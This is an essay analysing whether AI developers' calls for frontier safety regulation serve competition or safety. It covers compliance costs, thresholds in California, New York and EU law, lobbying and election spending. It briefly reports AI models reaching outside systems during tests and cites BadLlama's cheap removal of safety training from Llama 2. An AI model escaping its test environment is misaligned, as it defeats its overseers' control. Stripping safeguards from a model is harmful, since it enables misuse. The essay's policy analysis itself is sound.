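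Gomez's other example is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers obtained in 1985. They argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them. That resembles the argument for letting developers set AI safety standards by agreement. The comparison fits OpenAI's plan better than it fits a law written by Congress, although companies can influence Congress too. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. He told reporters that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

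Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, says the largest AI companies use their talk of safety to present themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and cloud providers, which brings them money and computing power that smaller companies cannot get. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). If he is right, this advantage does not depend on a law, and refusing to pass one would not remove it. A public test that any company could take might reduce it, because a small developer could then prove that its model was as safe as Anthropic's.

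### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

Suppose a rule costs each company it covers $10 million a year, enough to pay about 25 specialists $400,000 each. The pattern would be the same for any other fixed cost.

| Company's yearly revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest company pays 2,500 times as much as the largest. The smallest company might have to drop the product or sell itself to a bigger firm.

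If the largest company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers its $10 million once the rule brings in $20 million of business that would have gone to competitors. That is 0.04 per cent of its revenue, so Salop and Scheffman's condition is easy to meet. But a company that size could just as easily support the rule out of conviction, because $10 million hardly matters to it. Its support for a cheap rule is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

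The rules that Amodei proposed in November could cost the leaders much more than paperwork. If the government blocked a release and the delay cost the $50 billion company 1 per cent of a year's revenue, it would lose $500 million, fifty times the assumed cost of compliance. The wait before using a new model to build the next one applies only after a large gain in capability, so it would restrain a leader more than a company trying to catch up. A firm that mainly wanted to burden start-ups could have asked for something cheaper for itself, such as a long application form. Delay can hurt small firms too, because a start-up with a year's cash would use up a quarter of it during a three-month hold on its only product.

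The burden on a company also depends heavily on whether it pays once or for every model. If each model needed a $1 million assessment, a laboratory with one model would pay $1 million, while a software company with 40 custom models would pay $40 million. This is Sacks's worry about the long tail. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would mostly avoid this. A company would write a risk report every six months but only one safety framework. It would need a new system card only for a covered model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in a dangerous area, or that had materially weaker safeguards.

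There are few real estimates of what frontier rules would cost. The best-known European figures concern other parts of the EU's AI Act, such as those for software that screens job applicants. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that the quality-management system required for such a product would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Starting from the same study, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, warned in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000, or 4 per cent of turnover. Researchers from Renda's institute replied that much of this cost applied only to a firm without a quality-management system. Neither estimate is much use for working out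 what it costs to test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons.

### How a coverage threshold changes the result

That arithmetic assumes that the rule covers all three companies, but frontier laws exclude most companies through a coverage threshold. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws impose duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

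California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a test based on $100 million of computing costs, then amended it to follow California's computing and revenue tests. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and has no revenue test.

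| Rule | Computing test | Size test | Effect on a developer with $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Escapes the heavier duties; must publish a transparency report if its model passes the computing test |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue | Escapes the heavier duties |
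| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None | Covered if its model passes the computing test |
| Anthropic's June proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Exempt unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research |

Under three of these four rules, the company that would have paid 50 per cent of its revenue pays little or nothing. Lawfare noted that Amodei has often said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The June proposal does spare them. If a federal bill kept that proposal's size test, Sacks would be wrong to say that it would catch most start-ups, but he would be right if the bill's only test were a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

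The higher a rule's compute threshold, the smaller a fixed compliance cost is relative to the cost of a training run that reaches it. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A run at the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. A yearly compliance cost of $10 million would equal about 70 per cent of the cost of the final training run in the first case and 7 per cent in the second. Including failed runs and salaries would raise the cost of developing the model and lower both percentages.

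#### The companies near the line

A size test moves the problem to medium-sized companies. A company with $499 million in revenue avoids the heavier duties, while one with $501 million pays 2 per cent of its revenue to meet them, a hundred times the share that a $50 billion company pays. The companies most likely to challenge the leaders in the next few years may be about this size.

Many French labour rules have such a cliff at 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop at 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. An AI company can't easily hold its revenue at $499 million while its investors expect rapid growth, but it could delay training a larger model or sell itself to a company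 that already has a compliance department.

Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would reduce the problem without exempting anyone. Suppose the three companies in the first table each need $10 million of outside testing, and a levy takes the same percentage of each company's revenue to cover the $30 million total. The rate would be about 0.06 per cent, so the largest company would pay $29.7 million, the middle one about $300,000 and the smallest about $12,000. The levy would cover only work done by outside bodies, not the work a company has to do itself. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled or government funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent, but such funding would also help small firms.

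Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger. A laboratory with a $2 billion research budget but no revenue and no wealthy parent company would be exempt from California's heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal would cover it through the spending test.

#### How California set its line

The history of SB 53 gives some evidence about who benefits from its threshold. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

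Raising the revenue threshold exempted smaller companies from the heavier duties, which a plan to burden them would not have done. Dropping the audits is a more plausible case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it relieved the largest companies of outside scrutiny. Proving capture would also require showing that those companies sought the change and caused it.

California's penalties are small for a large company. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue and a tenth of the assumed cost of complying. A fixed penalty favours big companies, as a fixed compliance cost does. The EU, by contrast, can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

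California may soon require more of AI companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced on 18 November next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A misplaced threshold does little damage while companies' main duty is to publish documents, but it would matter much more if they needed permission to release a model.

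### What a computing test would miss

Sacks argued against a threshold of 10²⁵ operations partly by claiming that leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more (EconoTimes). Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had usually been too high.

The figure includes both pretraining and the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

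A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. Under SB 53, a company that trains one model above the threshold and five below it counts as a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish the law's transparency reports for the five. A competitor whose models all stay below the threshold is not a frontier developer, even if those models are just as capable.

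The disclosure helped Anthropic's side of the argument, and outsiders cannot easily check it. But it also implies that Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would probably cover many of the company's own models, while California's threshold would exempt most of them.

Some important models fall below even the European line. For a standard language model, the number of training operations is roughly

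6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 is the Chinese open-weight model behind the reasoning system that alarmed American investors in January 2025. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

The same formula suggests that most of Sacks's long tail would fall below the threshold of a computing test. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model by training it on a billion tokens of a company's own documents takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A company could do that more than 20,000 times before reaching 10²⁵.

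The company could still have a problem if the law also counted the operations that went into the original model. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later changes the developer makes, which leaves some doubt about how it treats a company that adapts somebody else's model. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A federal bill that copied this rule would answer much of Sacks's complaint.

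#### A fixed line moves in two directions

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains in models' abilities, so the threshold may become outdated sooner.

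Meanwhile, chips are improving and investors are putting more money into AI, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that the threshold could gradually cover more companies. A fixed threshold can therefore end up exempting dangerous models while covering ordinary ones.

California's response is to review the law's definitions every year. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour definitions that are simple, that let a company know before training whether the law will apply, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on computing power meets the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify, as years of mistaken public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude show. A capability test might be easier for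 outsiders to check, but a company can't be sure of the result before it has trained the model.

The department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general update them by regulation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 depends on keeping the definition of the frontier up to date. Requiring a vote on each change makes it harder for a regulator to extend the law quietly to small firms, but it also lets a bad threshold last longer. The EU can adjust more easily. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and a provider above that threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

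A tiered test would combine the strengths of both measures. Computing power could determine which companies must run a cheap set of capability tests, and the results could determine which of them face the expensive duties. A start-up with a large but harmless model would pay for the tests and little else. Anthropic's framework similarly suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

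### What happened in other industries

Regulation has often burdened small firms more than large ones. The closest precedent in technology is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the vendors that supplied them with advertising, analytics and other services. They found that websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement began. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

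The overall effects, including the 17 per cent increase in concentration, disappeared within months, by the end of 2018. Concentration stayed higher among advertising vendors, the group that regulators were watching most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect among phone apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. They did not compare these losses with the value of better privacy, so the study doesn't show whether the law was worth having.

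Banks' expenses show the fixed-cost pattern directly. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely reported in *Scale Matters* (2016) that compliance took 8.7 per cent of non-interest expenses at American community banks with under $100 million in assets, and 2.9 per cent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. The gap is much narrower than in the $10 million example because a small bank has fewer accounts and products to check, so its compliance cost is not completely fixed.

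Medicines are a better comparison for a rule that requires approval before release. Lacy Glenn Thomas, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), found that US drug regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller companies. Larger companies also became somewhat less productive, but they gained more in sales from the weaker competition than they lost. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this result. The regulation entrenched larger companies, but the public still has good reasons to keep it, since most people would not want drug companies to sell untested medicines.

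These studies are better evidence about rules with broad coverage than about frontier rules with a size test. The GDPR covers companies of almost every size, and small drug companies need approval just as large ones do. The evidence supports Sacks's warning about what would happen if Congress set the threshold too low or let the rule extend to smaller companies over time, but it doesn't show that a rule for a handful of very large developers would have the same effect.

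The GDPR result could carry over even with a good exemption, because the websites chose which vendors to drop, and a cautious buyer may prefer a supplier that has satisfied a regulator. A hospital might insist on an AI model that has passed the government's tests, even though the law exempts smaller developers from taking them. Letting exempt companies take the tests voluntarily at a subsidised price would help.

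### Open-weight models

Critics who build on open-weight models have the strongest reason to fear a badly designed rule. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story to argue that some AI executives were bootleggers who wanted a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and open-source competition. Andreessen's firm invests in such start-ups. In a joint statement published by Mozilla in October 2023, LeCun and other signatories said that openness helps independent researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports similar criticism that a standards body reportedly planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could leave out open-source developers.

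Open-weight developers, large or small, would find some of the proposed duties much harder to meet. Anthropic's framework would let a government agency, in extreme cases, require a company to restrict the use of a model it had already released. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to Claude, but the developer of an open-weight model could not. Under the framework, assessors would also judge a model's remaining risk after accounting for its safeguards, and a careful assessor would have to assume that somebody will remove those of an open-weight model. An open-weight model might therefore fail where an equally capable model kept on a company's own servers would pass.

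That would favour companies that keep their weights private, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while largely preserving its abilities. That model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, but doing the same to a model that could help design a pathogen would be a much bigger problem. An exemption for small firms would leave that problem unsolved if a small firm had published the model.

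The dispute is mostly about how much danger an open-weight model adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that this danger should be measured against what people could already do using the internet and other tools, and found that most studies of misuse had not done so. The US Commerce Department reached a compatible view in July 2024, when it recommended monitoring open-weight models and preparing to act, but not restricting them at that point. Both judgements depended on the models of the time. Agents have since become capable of attacking real companies, so open-weight models may now add more danger, at least for cyberattacks.

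The case for a strict American rule is weaker because the rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make several of the strongest open-weight models. If Congress stopped American companies from publishing a model with a dangerous ability, and a Chinese company published a similar one six months later, the rule would have delayed publication by six months. That delay might help people patch software or prepare defences. But an American start-up would have lost its business for good, and its customers would probably have moved to a closed American model or an open Chinese one.

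Kaplan's disclosure makes this harder for both sides. BackslashN argued that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous ones. Rules that covered only the largest companies would then miss part of the risk, but extending them to smaller developers would burden many harmless ones. Testing for specific dangerous abilities before publication seems the least damaging option, because a small or specialised open-weight model would pass easily, whereas requiring a licence to publish any weights would burden every developer in order to stop a few.

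### The barriers that exist already

The AI market would be hard to enter even without regulation. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. Kaplan's figures suggest that some frontier models now need less computing power than outsiders assumed, so this forecast may be too high. Even so, Mills notes that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already keep most start-ups out before they have to think about compliance. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2024 more than 90 partnerships and investments connecting AI developers with Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

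Spending $10 million on safety would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, which is unlikely to keep a company out of the market. The same sum could keep out a company spending $14 million. The risk that the rules would entrench incumbents is therefore concentrated among companies below the frontier, which a good threshold would exempt.

Sacks's preferred alternative, product liability, has fixed costs of its own. A large company has lawyers on staff and can survive a $100 million judgment, while a start-up may go bankrupt defending a case it would have won. If the start-up loses, it may have too little money to compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than the harm it could cause would justify. Insurers could spread some of the risk, but they would want evidence of the model's safety before setting a price, so the start-up would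 still have to pay for tests.

Governments that want more competition can widen access to computing power directly. SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. If the state pays for enough chips, the cluster could give university researchers and small developers computing power, which an exemption from a reporting rule cannot provide.

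## How the companies' words compare with their lobbying and conduct

A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself from competitors would back rules that were vague, that it already met, or that fell mainly on other firms, and it would resist any rule that let an outsider stop its own work. Its speeches might sound just like a sincere company's, so its positions on particular bills are better evidence of its motives.

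A company's support for a bill is stronger evidence of sincerity when the bill would place a heavier burden on the company. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a reader initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as self-interested. If a sincere company would support a burdensome bill 80 per cent of the time and a self-interested one 20 per cent of the time, support makes sincerity four times as likely as self-interest. If the bill would impose little burden, and the two would support it 90 and 80 per cent of the time, support moves the odds only to 9 to 8.

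Opposition to a bill is harder to interpret, since a company may sincerely think the bill is badly drafted. Letters and testimony are more useful than lobbying disclosures, because American companies have to report what they spent and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took.

### Positions on particular laws

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Raised concerns | Raised concerns |
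| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Opposed a ban without a federal law | Wanted relief from state laws | In favour | In favour |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse; asked for other ways to comply | Did not endorse | Did not endorse; praised it once it was law |

#### OpenAI

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the paper the following June. The issue was whether general-purpose systems should count as "high risk", a category with strict duties. According to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. On that view, a company that used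 GPT-3 to screen job applicants would carry the main burden, rather than OpenAI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* reports that Google and Microsoft had already made much the same argument.

OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels were consistent, and also convenient for the company. In both places it resisted strict rules for the products it was selling, and in Washington it accepted them for more powerful ones to come. The positions seemed to conflict because Perrigo's report came out a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but the paper was eight months older than his testimony, and he had asked for licences only above a high threshold. In the same month as the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then took the warning back.

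The draft that European legislators approved in June 2023 put more limited duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose systems, rather than treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Digital Watch counts this as a success for OpenAI's lobbying, but much larger companies wanted the same result, so it is hard to tell how much difference OpenAI made.

SB 1047 was a better test. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and it spared small companies, much as Altman had recommended to the Senate. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who wrote that the federal government should set the rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws" (quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). The bill's author, state senator Scott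 Wiener, replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI's preference meant no such law for some time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

OpenAI moved further from its 2023 position in 2025. In March the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in which participating companies would get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. In May, Altman, who had supported licensing two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous", The Washington Post reported. When California took up SB 53 that summer, OpenAI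 asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI then changed direction again and called for mandatory national safety rules, as Shah (2026) reported on 10 September in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The change followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers had reached outside systems during tests. The July attack on Hugging Face was a good reason to reconsider. However, several states had passed laws by then, and a national law might override them, which OpenAI had wanted in 2025. OpenAI's November post then left it to developers to set the limits. The company could remove much of the doubt about its motives by endorsing a specific bill that lets officials block its models and leaves state laws in place.

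#### Anthropic

Anthropic's record is closer to its words, though not fully consistent with them. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. Among other things, it wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to rely more on penalties after a disaster than on enforcement beforehand. These changes weakened the bill. In a letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) noted that legislators had adopted many of its amendments but not others, and judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The letter was tepid, but it helped a bill that would have bound Anthropic and that its main competitors were trying to stop.

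In 2025 Anthropic told the White House that the government should be able to test models for national-security risks, and did not ask it to override state laws. That spring the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times in June, and Mowshowitz quotes him recalling that he "publicly fought against" it because it came without any federal legislation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's position carried some political risk because the White House and much of the industry wanted to override state laws at the time.

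Endorsing SB 53 that September required less sacrifice from Anthropic, which said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. Its support for tighter controls on chip exports is also weak evidence of its motives. The controls restrict Nvidia and Chinese developers and give American developers an advantage, so a company that cared only about profit could support them too.

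Anthropic's call for a government power to block dangerous models faced a harder test in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let it restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports Yann LeCun's remark that the fear-mongering had finally paid off. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block training as well as release, when a company that wanted regulation only for its competitors might have stopped asking. Self-interest could explain this too, since a statute with a fixed procedure would protect Anthropic from another sudden order. But Anthropic could have asked for the procedure without the extra power.

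#### Google and Meta

Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns about SB 1047, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, Google favoured a national framework for frontier models over separate state rules. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

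Google also has a gap between its public statements and its lobbying. Hassabis signed the extinction statement and backed Amodei's plan for pacing, but he runs only one division of the company, and its lobbyists don't report to him. His endorsement is better evidence of his own views than of what Google will do when a bill reaches a vote.

Meta's conduct is closer to its words, because its leaders have seldom asked for strict rules. It refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Much of Meta's AI strategy at the time depended on open-weight models, and its opposition was no less self-interested than its rivals' support. Meta's size also weakens the case for citing its objections as the voice of small developers.

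### Promises that no law enforced

Companies have also made safety promises that nobody could compel them to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

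Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that made frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The company said it was honouring them.

Anthropic dropped a more important promise in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous, and in earlier versions the company committed to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Trent interpreted this to mean that the company would keep racing and "ask the state to make the race look like a safety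 program".

The prisoner's dilemma can be a real reason for such a change, but a dishonest company could also use it as an excuse. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which counts in its favour, though the delay was short and the company chose its length. The broken and diluted promises are a better argument for a law than against one, because the public has little reason to rely on voluntary commitments if even the companies that worry most about AI weaken theirs under competitive pressure.

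### What the companies spend

OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter.

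Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a watchdog group. POGO noted that Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) found that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. Some companies that have mostly resisted rules thus still outspend those calling for them, though the gap is closing.

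#### The election campaign

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups connected with the industry. Some of the groups were *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Others do not have to name their donors.

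Most of the attention went to two networks that wanted different things.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Leading backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Amodei gave $1 million himself |
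| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). It was modelled on a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The main demand was a single national framework in place of state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Meta set up its own super PACs for state races, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million.

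Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that contest, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. The figures in the table come from a later tally and add up to slightly more. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent but did not gain an obvious ally.

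The networks were more cautious in the autumn, when polls showed growing hostility to AI and data centres. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

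In the Bores race, the side that wanted more regulation outspent the other by nearly two to one, but lost. That spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

#### What the donations reveal

Brockman's position is the hardest to reconcile with the developers' requests. He co-wrote OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence after helping to fund Leading the Future, a network that tried to defeat a candidate who had written a frontier safety law. His donations were personal, and a person can oppose 50 state laws and still want a national one. But Leading the Future wants that national law to be light, so OpenAI's critics can reasonably ask whether Brockman would support a strict federal bill if one came to a vote.

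The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money does not go to elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because a group that receives money for policy education can spend more of its other donations on campaigning. The gifts match Anthropic's public position, but they also bought influence for a company with a large stake in how Congress writes the law. Voters who agree with Anthropic may still object to that.

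### Wei and colleagues' study of influence

Election spending is easy to count, but it may not be the main way companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, with a few in Britain and the EU. They included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and no one invited worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

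| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only the helpful ones |
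| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and personal ties with journalists |

Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, though another expected them to become so. By 2026 that prediction looked sound.

Companies can set the regulatory agenda without lying. Wei and colleagues point to companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and one expert worried that announcing them in effect sets the agenda for regulation. Another compared arguing with companies over technical questions to debating military strategy with generals, who know more of the statistics and can always produce others. OpenAI's choice of perplexity as the measure for a limit could also set the agenda. Perplexity may be a good measure, but once everyone is debating it, fewer people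 ask whether someone other than the developers should choose the limit.

#### Too little regulation or too much

Sacks and other critics accuse the developers of wanting too much regulation, but most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to want to protect them, a reason that no longer holds.

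*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have often used existing regulation to their advantage but in recent decades have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors. The four developers' positions on SB 1047 and on state laws fit this pattern, since three of the four mostly worked to weaken or block rules that would have bound them.

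The experts disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. One thought that some companies really care about public safety. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. That explanation fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 well but fits the November proposal poorly, because no developer already lets the government block its training runs.

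#### How far to trust the study

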